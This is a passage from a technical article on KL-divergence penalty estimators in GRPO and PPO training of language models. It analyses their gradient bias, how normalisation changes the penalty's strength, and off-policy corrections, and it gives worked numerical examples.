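In the loss, k1 acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise, but most programs have already subtracted a better one. In the earlier baseline example, subtracting the average reward reduced the policy gradient's standard deviation to 0.24. Putting k1 in the loss raises it to 0.28 at β = 0.1 and to 0.64 at β = 1. At β = 1, even a sample of A, the better answer, pushes the probability of A down. A small β adds little noise, so putting k1 in the loss by mistake looks like training without a penalty, as Liu and colleagues saw in their language-model runs.

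Tang and Munos also consider subtracting a baseline from k1 when it is in the reward. They recommend the average of k1 over the other samples in the batch. This average approximates the true divergence, which they describe as a nearly optimal baseline. In their simulations, the baseline reduced the noise only slightly. In the two-response example, subtracting the true divergence of 0.193 raises the gradient's standard deviation from 0.256 to 0.333, while a baseline of −0.639 would remove the noise. The average gradient is 0.222 with either baseline or none.

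### k2 works in the loss

The derivative of ½(log π − log π_ref)² is the log-ratio times ∇log π, so k2 in the loss gives the same update as k1 in the reward for every sample. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, averaging 0.172 in the example when the true value is 0.193, its gradient is unbiased. Its path-wise derivative equals the score-function term of k1, and the average of that term is the whole gradient of the true divergence.

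Tang and Munos wrote down both forms in June 2025 and noted that they give the same gradient. Liu and colleagues presented this equivalence as their own discovery in October. Zhang and Ba reach the same result, and summarize it by saying that k1 has the right value but the wrong gradient, while the reverse is true of k2.

A program can also have both at once. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes an estimator called k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. In code this is

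```
k3_plus = stop_gradient(k3 - k2) + k2
```

The value of the loss doesn't affect the weights, so k3+ trains the policy exactly as k2 does and changes only the logged loss value.

A penalty using k1 in the reward and one using k2 in the loss can stop being equivalent when the program rescales rewards. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged. If one of four responses is correct, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the division makes the reward term 2.3 times as large. This weakens the penalty relative to the reward, as though β were 0.43 times its nominal value. On a harder question, where one response in 64 is correct, the factor falls to 0.12 and the penalty is weaker still.

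If the program instead subtracts βk1 from the reward before normalising, the division scales both terms by the same factor. But when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the only differences left come from the penalty, and dividing by their standard deviation gives them full weight however small β is. A program with group normalisation and k1 in the reward should probably discard such groups or leave out the division.

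### k3 in the loss gives the forward KL

With k3 in the loss, the coefficient is 1 − δ. The 1 averages to nothing, as it did for k1. The δ turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference:

E[ (1 − δ) ∇log π(y) ] = −Σ_y π(y) · (π_ref(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y) = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. (Tang and Munos swap the two names and call this divergence the reverse KL.) In the example, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.300, the policy's probability of A minus the reference's.

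All of this comes from k3's control variate, δ − 1. Tang and Munos show this by restoring the free multiplier λ, which makes the estimate −log δ + λ(δ − 1). Its gradient in the loss is λ∇KL(π_ref‖π). With λ = 0 there is no penalty, with λ = 2 the penalty is twice as strong as with k3 (λ = 1), and with λ = −1 it pushes the policy away from the reference. The estimate is unbiased for every λ, so being unbiased can't be what makes k3 work in the loss.

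An estimate in the loss gives exactly the right gradient when k is the same number for every response, because the missing score-function term, E[k ∇log π], is then k · E[∇log π] = 0. In the two-response example, λ = 0.739 makes the estimate 0.193 whichever response is drawn, and the loss gives the correct gradient, 0.739 · 0.300 = 0.222. A program that sums over all possible outcomes instead of sampling them also gets the gradient right, because the probabilities π(y) appear explicitly in the sum and automatic differentiation accounts for how they change. Such a sum is impossible for whole responses but feasible for the distribution over a single next token.

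### k3 in the reward can push the policy away

With k3 in the reward, only the score-function term survives. The two parts must add up to the true gradient, so the score-function term is the true gradient minus the path-wise derivative:

E[ k3 ∇log π(y) ] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

In the example this is 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078. The sign is wrong, so the penalty increases the probability of A, which the policy already produces too often.

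This happens because k3 is never negative. The policy produces B less often than the reference does, so k1 is negative for B, and subtracting it from the reward gives B a bonus. Subtracting k3 instead penalizes both responses, A by 0.095 and B by 0.584. B is the rarer response and gets the larger penalty, so training makes it even rarer. Non-negativity is one of k3's main attractions as an estimate of the divergence, but it causes this problem when k3 is used in the reward.

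With two responses and a uniform reference, putting k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference at every policy except the reference itself. With other references, it can push the policy toward the reference or away from it. For example, if the reference gives one response a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.2, the gradient is 0.030, which has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the true value of 0.130. Close to the reference, the forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient, so they nearly cancel and leave almost no penalty.

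Putting k3 in both places restores the correct gradient, as Shah and colleagues show. In the single-action case the repair is exact for every sample, because the coefficients add up to

(δ − 1 − log δ) + (1 − δ) = −log δ

The program then makes exactly the same update as with k1 in the reward, so the extra code has no benefit. The repair also requires an estimate with the correct average. With k2 in both places, the two parts add up to the gradient of k2's average, which in the example is 22% too small.

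### How the two coefficients differ far from the reference

Near the reference, −log δ and 1 − δ are almost equal, because 1 − δ is the first-order approximation to −log δ around δ = 1. Liu and colleagues call relying on this approximation the "Taylor trap", because the two coefficients quickly diverge as the policy moves away from the reference.

| π(y)/π_ref(y) | Intended coefficient, −log δ | k3 in loss, 1 − δ |
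|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −999 |

The program in effect subtracts β times the coefficient from the response's reward. As a response becomes much more likely under the policy than under the reference, the intended deduction keeps growing, but the deduction under k3 never exceeds β. At β = 0.1, the intended deduction is 0.69 for a response that is a thousand times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and 1.38 for one that is a million times as likely. The k3 deduction is 0.1 in both cases.

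This upper tail matters most for reward hacking. A response that exploits an error in the reward model is typically rare under the reference and becomes common during training. As it becomes more common, the gradient of the intended penalty pushes against it more and more strongly, but with k3 in the loss, that push levels off almost immediately.

In the lower tail, where the policy has nearly stopped producing a response that is still likely under the reference, k3 in the loss gives the rare sample of that response a very large gradient toward the reference. Suppose the policy in the two-response example has moved to (0.99, 0.01). The true gradient is 0.045, and k3 in the loss averages 0.49, about eleven times as much. But 99% of that average comes from the 1% of samples that are B, each of which contributes 48.5. Most batches of ten samples contain no B, and their average gradient is 0.005.

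Whether k3 in the loss is stronger or weaker than the intended penalty therefore depends on whether one looks at a typical sample or the average. Liu and colleagues describe it as weaker, which is true for a typical sample from a policy that has concentrated on a few responses. Its average can be much stronger, but only because of rare, very large gradients. Many training programs cap the size of each gradient, which would shrink these large ones, so k3 is probably closer to the weaker penalty Liu and colleagues describe in practice.

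The variance of 1 − δ is the chi-squared divergence of π_ref from π, which also makes k3 a poor estimate at large divergences. *DeepSeekMath* limits the problem by applying k3 to single tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, applies the estimates to whole responses. In that setting, using k3 in the loss caused spikes in the gradient, while using k2 kept it stable.

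Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded alternative for anyone who needs more stability. It comes from the loss used for MiniMax-01, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and minimises

½ Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))²

Its coefficient is π(y) − π_ref(y), which always lies between −1 and 1. The coefficient therefore can't become very large, but the penalty also barely responds to changes in the probability of rare responses. If a response has probability one in a million under π_ref and one in a thousand under π, its coefficient is about 0.001, whereas −log δ is 6.91. Whole responses almost always have tiny probabilities, so the penalty on them would practically vanish.

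### Where k3 in the loss leads

Training with k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, and the coefficients show why. Including the reward, the weight on each response's score function is r(y) − β(1 − δ). A constant weight averages to zero, and any other weights shift probability towards the responses with the larger ones. If the policy can be any distribution, training therefore settles only when the weight is the same for every response. With Λ for a constant, this means

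r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, so π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

With the correct coefficient, the same argument implies that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is constant, which gives the exponential formula for π*. Λ has no simple formula in general, but the total probability falls as Λ rises, so a program can use bisection to find the value that makes the total equal 1.

When A earns 1, B earns 0 and β = 0.1, the condition is

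0.05/(Λ − 1) + 0.05/Λ = 1

The solution larger than 1 is Λ = 1.0525, which gives B a probability of 0.05/1.0525 ≈ 0.048, about a thousand times its probability under the intended objective. The gap depends strongly on β:

| β | B under the intended objective | B with k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

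A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. As the penalty weakens, B's share falls roughly in proportion to β under k3, but exponentially in 1/β under the intended objective. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio at both optima as under the reference.

On these figures, k3 in the loss preserves more of what the reference would have written, but it can be the less cautious choice when the rewarded response is very rare under the reference. Suppose A is a single response with a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and B is everything the reference normally writes, all earning 0. At β = 0.1, the intended optimum produces A about 2% of the time, while the optimum for k3 in the loss produces it 90% of the time.

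The forward KL grows only when the policy makes the reference's usual responses less likely, and cutting all their probabilities to a tenth raises it by log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, however rare A was under the reference. For small β, about β of the probability stays with the usual responses and the rest goes to A. This is welcome if A is a correct proof that the model almost never finds, but if A is a string that fools a reward model, the penalty has not prevented the over-optimization that Ouyang and colleagues adopted it to limit.

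However, training can reach this optimum only if it samples A at some point, and it may never sample a one-in-a-million response. In addition, GRPO computes k3 for each token, so its behaviour over whole responses isn't simply that of a forward KL between responses.

### A test with 100 responses

Tang and Munos checked the theory on problems small enough to solve exactly. Each had 100 possible responses, or "arms", and a policy with one adjustable logit per response. They drew the reference's logits from a standard normal distribution and added normal noise to them to get the starting policy's logits. They repeated every experiment 100 times, usually with four samples per update and a learning rate of 1.

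The first test measured the error of the gradient estimate itself. With the correct form, the error kept falling as the number of samples grew, but with k1 or k3 in the loss it levelled off, because averaging over more samples reduces noise but not bias.

Next they left out the reward and tried to bring the policy back to the reference. The correct gradient did this. The divergence rose with k1 in the loss, as expected when pure noise moves the logits at random. With k3 in the loss it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. The fall makes sense because the forward and reverse KL are both zero at the reference. It may have been slower because the samples were small. Four draws from 100 responses often miss the ones that the policy has nearly dropped, and these contribute most of k3's gradient.

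Tang and Munos's most telling experiment added a random reward for each response and started the policy at the reference. They tracked KL(π‖π*), the distance from the policy to the optimum of the intended objective. With the correct gradient, this distance shrank, and it ended up smaller when each update used more samples. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy got no closer to π* than it was at the start.

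They also measured the k3 runs' final distance from the forward-KL optimum. That distance kept falling as they used 16 and then 64 samples per update, while the distance to π* levelled off. So the policy was converging to the optimum of a different objective.

These idealised conditions show the size of the error only when the policy moves well away from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found little difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient, which they attribute to the policy's small divergence from its reference.

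### Is k3 in the loss a bug?

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug, and they contrast their view with that of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, who treat the choice of divergence as part of the design of an algorithm. The latter paper starts from the observation that k3 is an estimate of the unnormalised KL divergence,

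UKL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] + Σ_y ( π_ref(y) − π(y) )

The second sum corrects for any difference in total probability, which matters if one of the two distributions doesn't sum to one. So the δ − 1 in k3 makes this correction as well as reducing noise.

The unnormalised KL doesn't justify GRPO's use of k3 in the loss, however. A language model's probabilities sum to one whatever its weights are, so the correction and its gradient are both zero. The unnormalised KL therefore has the same gradient as the ordinary reverse KL, which is 0.222 in the example, while k3 in the loss still gives 0.300.

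Zhang and colleagues don't defend GRPO's version either. They argue that its KL term lacks an importance weight, w = π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that produced the sample, and they replace k3 with w · k3. Their concern is with outdated samples, but the weight also matters for fresh ones. When π_old equals π, w is exactly 1, yet its derivative is ∇log π(y), because only the numerator depends on the weights. The product rule then gives

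∇(w · k3) = k3 ∇log π(y) + ∇k3

which is the score-function term plus the path-wise derivative. On fresh samples, the importance weight that Zhang and colleagues found missing is the same thing as the score-function term that Tang and Munos found missing. The fix works only if the program differentiates through w. If it applies `stop_gradient` to w, the weight is just the number 1 and k3 in the loss behaves as before.

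Zhang and colleagues also give a version that uses the forward KL deliberately. Their reference is the policy that generated the samples, and the penalty in the loss is w − 1 − log w, which has the form of k3 with w in place of δ. Differentiating it directly is correct because the distribution of the samples doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient has no score-function term. Neither direction of the KL was consistently better in their training runs.

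The two papers agree on nearly all of the mathematics. They differ on what to call an implementation whose penalty is useful but doesn't match its formula. For GRPO, "bug" seems the fairer word. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* contains KL(π‖π_ref), and, as Liu and colleagues point out, the paper justified k3 as an unbiased estimate of that divergence. An unbiased estimate of the value need not have an unbiased gradient, and the forward KL was a by-product of using k3. A forward-KL penalty can still be a sensible choice, especially when the reward comes from a reliable check and the aim is to keep a variety of answers. But a team that wants it should write it into the objective and choose β for it, because the same β has quite different effects under the two divergences.

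*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a collection of practical lessons, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still has this bug, long after papers described it. It advises putting the KL penalty in the reward until libraries include the importance-weighted version of k3. It also advises recording with every result which estimator was used and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

Users can usually move the KL penalty between the reward and the loss by changing settings. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward for three popular libraries. In veRL and SkyRL, the user turns on `use_kl_in_reward` and selects the plain log-ratio. In OpenRLHF, the user selects `k1` and leaves `use_kl_loss` off. A fourth library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss term.

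## Whole responses: how the penalty spreads over tokens

If a program treats a whole response as one action, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss both give the correct gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Most programs instead apply the estimate to each token and add up the results. With the penalty in the loss, that sum gives only part of the gradient, because an early token also changes the context for later tokens.

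### What a token-level loss leaves out

Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t and s_t for its score function:

ℓ_t = log[ π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ], s_t = ∇log π(y_t | y_<t)

The whole response has log-ratio Σ_j ℓ_j and score Σ_t s_t, so the single-action formula becomes

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ (Σ_j ℓ_j)(Σ_t s_t) ]

Multiplying this out gives a term ℓ_j s_t for every pair of tokens. When j comes before t, ℓ_j is already fixed by the time the policy draws token t, and s_t averages zero over that draw, so the term vanishes. The remaining terms are

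∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t ( Σ_{j≥t} ℓ_j ) s_t ]

The weight on each token's score is now the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, called its cost-to-go. Tang and Munos separate the token's own log-ratio from the later ones:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t ℓ_t s_t ] + E[ Σ_t ( Σ_{j>t} ℓ_j ) s_t ]

A correct token-level loss, such as k2 applied to each token, gives only the first average, which holds the preceding text fixed. It leaves out the second, the effect of each token on the divergences after it. Summing exactly over the vocabulary at each position makes the first average less noisy but still leaves out the second.

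For example, suppose a response starts with C or D, and the policy and the reference both give each token probability 0.5. After C, their distributions are identical. After D, the policy is (0.8, 0.2) over A and B and the reference is (0.5, 0.5), a divergence of 0.193 nats. The total divergence is 0.5 · 0.193 = 0.096 nats, and making D less likely would reduce it. Raising the logit of D increases D's probability at a rate of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so the full gradient on that logit is 0.25 · 0.193 = 0.048. The token-level loss gives that logit no gradient, because the first token's own log-ratio is zero.

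This changes the policy that training converges to. Suppose every response that starts with C earns 0.7, D followed by A earns 1, D followed by B earns 0, and β = 0.721. After D, both versions of the gradient lead to a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, as in the two-response example. Choosing D then earns 0.8 on average, but is worth only 0.661 after the penalty. That is less than the 0.7 from C, so the optimal policy chooses D 48.7% of the time. With the token-level loss, the later penalty doesn't affect the first token, so D is valued at 0.8 and the policy converges to choosing it 53.5% of the time.

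In general, if later behaviour is the same, the omission multiplies the odds of D over C by e raised to the extra divergence that follows D. Here that factor is e^0.193 ≈ 1.21. If D led to 8 more nats of divergence than C, the factor would be about 3,000.

### The case for leaving it out

Zhang and Ba write out the same two sets of weights but reach the opposite practical conclusion. They argue that training on long reasoning with reliable rewards should use the token-level penalty, even though the sequence-level one matches the objective.

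Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% over seven question sets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. Like WARP, their own method uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. GRPO with that reference and a token-level penalty reached 34.8%. But WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, so the gap can't be attributed to the KL term alone. In Tang and Munos's distillation experiment, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the token-level one.

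Noise may explain why the full gradient does badly on long responses. If each token contributes 0.01 nats of KL, its log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 10,000 roughly independent tokens, the sum of the log-ratios has a standard deviation of about 14. This sum is the first token's weight in the gradient, so the weight is about a hundred times as noisy as the token's own log-ratio.

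The full gradient also discourages length. At 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning add a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The RLHF objective does include this penalty, but a team that wants long reasoning may not want it. In that case the token-level penalty is a reasonable choice, as long as the team doesn't describe it as the sequence-level KL.

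### Adding up k3

With k3 in the loss, each token's coefficient is 1 − δ_t, where δ_t is the ratio δ for that token. For a given preceding text this gives the forward-KL gradient, as in the single-action case. Over whole responses the average is

E[ Σ_t ∇KL( π_ref(· | y_<t) ‖ π(· | y_<t) ) ]

The factor δ_t reweights the next token to the reference distribution, but the preceding text still comes from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses, KL(π_ref‖π), instead averages the same per-token terms over preceding text from the reference. If the policy in the example chose D 90% of the time, k3 would give the logit of A after D a gradient of 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27. The sequence-level forward KL would give 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15, since the reference chooses D half the time.

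Tang and Munos conclude that the sum isn't a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. The example supports the stronger claim that it isn't the gradient of any function. If it were, changing the logit of A would change the gradient on the logit of D at the same rate as changing the logit of D changes the gradient on the logit of A. Under k3, the gradient on the logit of D is π(D) − 0.5, which doesn't depend on the logit of A. The gradient on the logit of A is π(D) · (π(A | D) − 0.5), which does depend on the logit of D.

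A token-level reverse-KL loss fails the same test. Shah and colleagues warn that following such a field can be unstable, because nothing guarantees stable behaviour near an optimum, but k3 in the loss was stable in their runs.

### The penalty in PPO's returns

PPO usually gets the later terms right without any special correction. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, sets out the usual arrangement: every token has a reward of −βℓ_t, and the last one also receives the reward model's score R. The return from token t is the sum of all rewards from there on:

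G_t = R − β Σ_{j≥t} ℓ_j

The second term is β times the cost-to-go, so a policy gradient weighted by these returns is the full gradient of the penalised objective.

This requires a discount factor γ of 1. With γ below 1, a reward n tokens later is multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and a 500-token response, the first token's return includes less than 1% of R but about a fifth of the total penalty, if the divergence is spread evenly over the tokens. The effective β at that token is therefore about 30 times the nominal value. Lambert notes that nearly all RLHF implementations set γ = 1, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no good reason to count early tokens less.

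The learned value function V also affects the penalty. PPO computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up one-step prediction errors with a decay factor λ. With γ = 1,

A_t = Σ_{n≥0} λⁿ [ r_{t+n} + V_{t+n+1} − V_{t+n} ]

where r_t is the reward for token t and V_t is the predicted return from that point. At λ = 1 the predictions cancel except for the first, leaving G_t − V_t. Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical setting. A log-ratio 20 tokens later then enters directly with a weight of 0.36, and one 100 tokens later with a weight of 0.006. The rest of the later penalty has to come through V.

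If V is accurate, this works for any λ. In the example with no reward, V is −0.096β at the start, 0 after C and −0.193β after D. At λ = 0, the advantage of the first token is −0.096β for D and +0.096β for C. Sampling either token pushes the logit of D down by 0.048β, so the choice of sample adds no noise.

The value function V is trained on returns that include the KL penalty, but many programs initialize it from the reward model, which predicts only the score. Until V learns to predict the penalty too, PPO gives too little weight to KL terms from much later tokens. If λ = 0 and V ignores KL entirely, the penalty reduces to the token-level version, in which each token is penalized only for its own KL term.

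### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation σ weakens a KL penalty in the loss, and the amount depends on the success rate p. For a reward of 0 or 1, σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the update for one prompt is

(1/σ) ∇E[r] − β ∇KL = (1/σ) ( ∇E[r] − βσ ∇KL )

The effective coefficient is therefore βσ. It is at most half of β, and it changes as the policy improves.

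Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows this process over repeated rounds. Each round normalises by the previous policy's success rate, leaves out clipping and solves for the best policy exactly, using the true reverse KL. Without the small constant that keeps the divisor above zero, the odds of success after round n are

p_n/(1 − p_n) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp( 1/(βσ_{n−1}) )

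where p_ref is the reference's success rate. Mroueh proves that a fixed point of this process always lies above p_ref.

GRPO's success rate can also end up far above the intended optimum. If the reference succeeds half the time and β = 1, the RLHF objective is maximized at a success rate of 73%. Successive rounds of GRPO give 88%, 96% and 99.3%, and continue towards 100%, because every improvement shrinks σ and so weakens the penalty further. At β = 2, GRPO settles at about 76%, compared with the intended 62%. For this reference, it settles below 100% only if β is above about 1.5, which is far above the values in common use.

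*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes the same effect as a change of objective. It shows that, for a binary reward, the normalised gradient is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) adds that the bias towards very easy and very hard prompts follows from this objective, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%.

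The result is different if the program subtracts β Σ_t ℓ_t from the reward before normalising. The divisor σ̃ is then the standard deviation of the penalised rewards, and for a large group the update is

(1/σ̃) ( ∇E[r] − β ∇KL )

This keeps β at its nominal value and leaves π* as the optimum for each prompt. It causes a problem near π*, where all responses have nearly the same penalised reward and σ̃ is therefore close to zero. Dividing by σ̃ then keeps the steps from shrinking as the policy approaches π*.

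*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* calls this placement structurally incorrect because it distorts the arcsine objective. That is true if the arcsine objective is the goal, but relative to the RLHF objective, it is the KL term in the loss, not this placement, that changes how strongly divergence is penalized.

The paper's own method, FRPO, computes the GRPO advantage from the original reward and then subtracts β Σ_{j≥t} ℓ_j from it at each token t. This restores the missing terms from later tokens and requires only one running sum, with no value network. But the effective coefficient is still βσ, because FRPO subtracts the penalty after GRPO has divided by σ.

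Dropping the division by σ fixes this. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO comes close to the RLHF objective if it subtracts the mean reward without dividing by σ and corrects the KL term with an importance weight. The variant Dr. GRPO also drops the division. Lambert points out a drawback of doing so, which is that prompts with only a few correct answers count for less, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

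### Dividing by response length

GRPO also averages over the T tokens of each response. Let A be the response's advantage and c_t the coefficient from the KL term. The response contributes

(1/T) Σ_t ( A − βc_t ) s_t

Dividing this loss by the response length T doesn't change the tradeoff between reward and divergence within a response, because it makes the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both T times smaller. The loss contains β times the average KL per token, so a nat of divergence over the whole response adds only β/T to it, which can make the penalty look weaker relative to the reward than it is.

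The effective penalty coefficient falls to β/T if the program divides only the penalty by length, for instance by subtracting the average log-ratio, rather than the sum, from the reward. The table compares the cases for β = 0.05, a response of 1,000 tokens and a group with one correct answer in four (σ = 0.43).

| Where the penalty enters | Effective β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio, subtracted from the reward before normalising | β | 0.05 |
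| Average log-ratio, subtracted from the reward before normalising | β/T | 0.00005 |
| In the loss, with both terms averaged over tokens | βσ | 0.022 |
| In the loss, with only the KL term averaged over tokens | βσ/T | 0.00002 |
| In the loss, with both terms averaged and no division by σ | β | 0.05 |

The rows for the loss describe the strength of the token-level penalty, which still lacks the later terms.

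Even when dividing by length leaves β unchanged, it changes how much each response counts. In Lambert's example of a batch with a 4-token and a 7-token response, averaging within each response gives each token a weight of 1/4 in the shorter one and 1/7 in the longer one. When all answers in a group earn the same reward, only the penalty acts, and it pulls each token in a 1,000-token response towards the reference a tenth as hard as each token in a 100-token response.

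The reward term is also biased by response length. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), training reinforces each token of a correct answer more strongly if the answer is short, and discourages each token of a wrong answer less if the answer is long. Responses therefore get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. The paper describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where positive and negative samples roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses.

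Two other rules give every token in a batch equal weight. DAPO, another GRPO variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. Neither rule changes β, as long as the KL term is divided the same way as the reward term.

### Reducing the noise

Dropping the past terms is the simplest way to make the full gradient less noisy. It removes almost half of the products ℓ_j s_t without changing the gradient's average. The noise falls most near the end of a response. At the last of 500 tokens, the undivided sum contains 500 log-ratios, but only one depends on that token. If the log-ratios are independent and equally noisy, the sum's standard deviation is about 22 times that of the one relevant term.

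RLOO keeps the KL terms from earlier tokens in each token's advantage. As Lambert describes, it sums the KL over the response, subtracts the total from the reward and gives every token the same advantage. Its baseline is the average penalised reward of the other responses to the prompt, hence the name "leave one out".

The group mean that GRPO subtracts from each response's reward includes that reward. With G responses, this multiplies the expected reward gradient by (G − 1)/G, even without the division by σ. A KL term in the loss isn't scaled down, so the effective β rises by a factor of G/(G − 1), which is an increase of a third for groups of 4 but under 2% for groups of 64.

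For whole responses, Tang and Munos's leave-one-out baseline is the average total log-ratio of the other responses. It is hard to combine with the removal of past terms, though they present the two as complementary. That average may be a sensible baseline for the first token, but it would mostly add noise for the last token, where only one log-ratio remains. Tang and Munos note that useful baselines for individual tokens are hard to compute. PPO tries to learn them with its value function.

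Another option is to replace the later log-ratios with the exact next-token divergences that Amini and colleagues use to estimate the KL, which leaves the average unchanged. In the example with C and D, all of the following estimates of the gradient on the logit of D average 0.048:

| Weight on the first token's score | Standard deviation for one response |
|---|---|
| Sampled log-ratios | 0.202 |
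| Sampled log-ratios minus a baseline of 0.096 | 0.196 |
| Exact later divergence | 0.048 |
| Exact later divergence minus a baseline of 0.096 | 0 |

The baseline alone barely helps here, because most of the noise comes from whether the policy draws A or B after D. In real responses, some noise would remain even with exact divergences, because the text before each token is still random.

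## Reused and outdated samples

The gradient formulas so far assume that the current policy generated every response. Most training runs break this assumption. Generating text is slow, so they reuse responses or generate them in advance. Responses from an earlier or slightly different policy are called off-policy samples. They distort both the KL penalty and the reward term, but GRPO corrects only the reward term.

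### How samples become off-policy

The oldest cause of outdated samples is making several updates per batch. For example, a program might generate a large batch of responses, split it into 16 parts and take a gradient step on each. By the last step, the policy that generated the responses is 15 updates behind the current one.

Asynchronous training lengthens the delay between generating a response and training on it. In synchronous training, as *DORA* (2026) describes, no step can begin until every response from the previous one is complete, so one long response holds up all the machines. Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time and accept responses from older versions of the policy, usually up to a fixed number of versions back. The policy can also be updated while a long response is still being generated, which *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls generation staleness.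 If the generating machines load the new weights partway through, the beginning and end of the response come from different policies.

Samples can be off-policy even when the weights are identical. Training systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, models the discrepancy as a shift in the token's log odds that is typically about the same size however confident the model is. A shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 0.01 by about 10%, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1%, so unlikely tokens have the largest relative errors. In mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their modules for each token, the two programs may also choose different modules for the same text.

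In the two-response example, the policy is at (0.8, 0.2) and the reference is at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an older policy, π_old = (0.6, 0.4), generated the batch. The score function is still 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, but its average over the batch is 0.6 · 0.2 − 0.4 · 0.8 = −0.2 instead of zero. Several earlier results relied on that average being zero. For instance, k1 in the loss was harmless noise when the average was zero, but minimising it now makes the old policy's responses less likely. This pushes the current policy away from the old one and, in this example, further from the reference.

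### The penalty inside PPO's clipping

PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio ρ = π/π_old and clips the result. Liu and colleagues point out that when the KL is in the reward, the penalty is part of the advantage, so it is multiplied by the same ratio and clipped in the same way. The ratio corrects for outdated samples, but clipping can remove the penalty's effect.

In the example, ρ is 1.33 for A and 0.5 for B, both outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. If A earns 1, B earns 0 and β is small, the advantage still favours A. The policy has already moved past the clipping range in that direction, so clipping sets both gradients to zero, including the part that comes from the KL. If β is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the reward, the advantage favours B instead, and PPO keeps the gradients that move the policy back. A penalty in a separate, unclipped loss term continues to pull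 the policy towards the reference even after clipping has set the reward's gradient to zero.

A second error arises because PPO programs usually compute the log-ratio once, when they score the batch, and reuse it for every update. They use log(π_old/π_ref) instead of the correct log(π/π_ref). In the example, this gives a penalty gradient of 0.065 instead of 0.222, even with the right importance weights. The missing 0.157 is the gradient of KL(π‖π_old), which measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch. The next batch's log-ratios will include that movement, and clipping limits it in the meantime, so the error is usually much smaller than in this example. Liu and colleagues recommend recomputing the coefficient on every pass through the batch.

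They also propose a version that clips the reward and KL terms separately, so that each can have its own clipping range. Their formula for the KL term takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, as PPO does for the reward, but it should take the larger because the objective subtracts this term. As printed, the formula removes the penalty for tokens that have moved away from the reference during the batch, which is where the penalty is needed. In the example, it removes the penalty for both A and B.

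### Weighting k3

GRPO applies the ratio to the reward but not to k3. Zhang and colleagues derive the missing correction by rewriting the intended average over π as an average over π_old:

Σ_y π(y) k3(y) = Σ_y π_old(y) · [ π(y)/π_old(y) ] · k3(y) = E_old[ w · k3 ], with w = π(y)/π_old(y)

For GRPO, y is a single token and the preceding text is fixed. The sampling distribution π_old does not depend on the weights of the current model, so everything that does depend on them is now inside the brackets, where automatic differentiation can find it. Since ∇w = w ∇log π(y), the product rule gives

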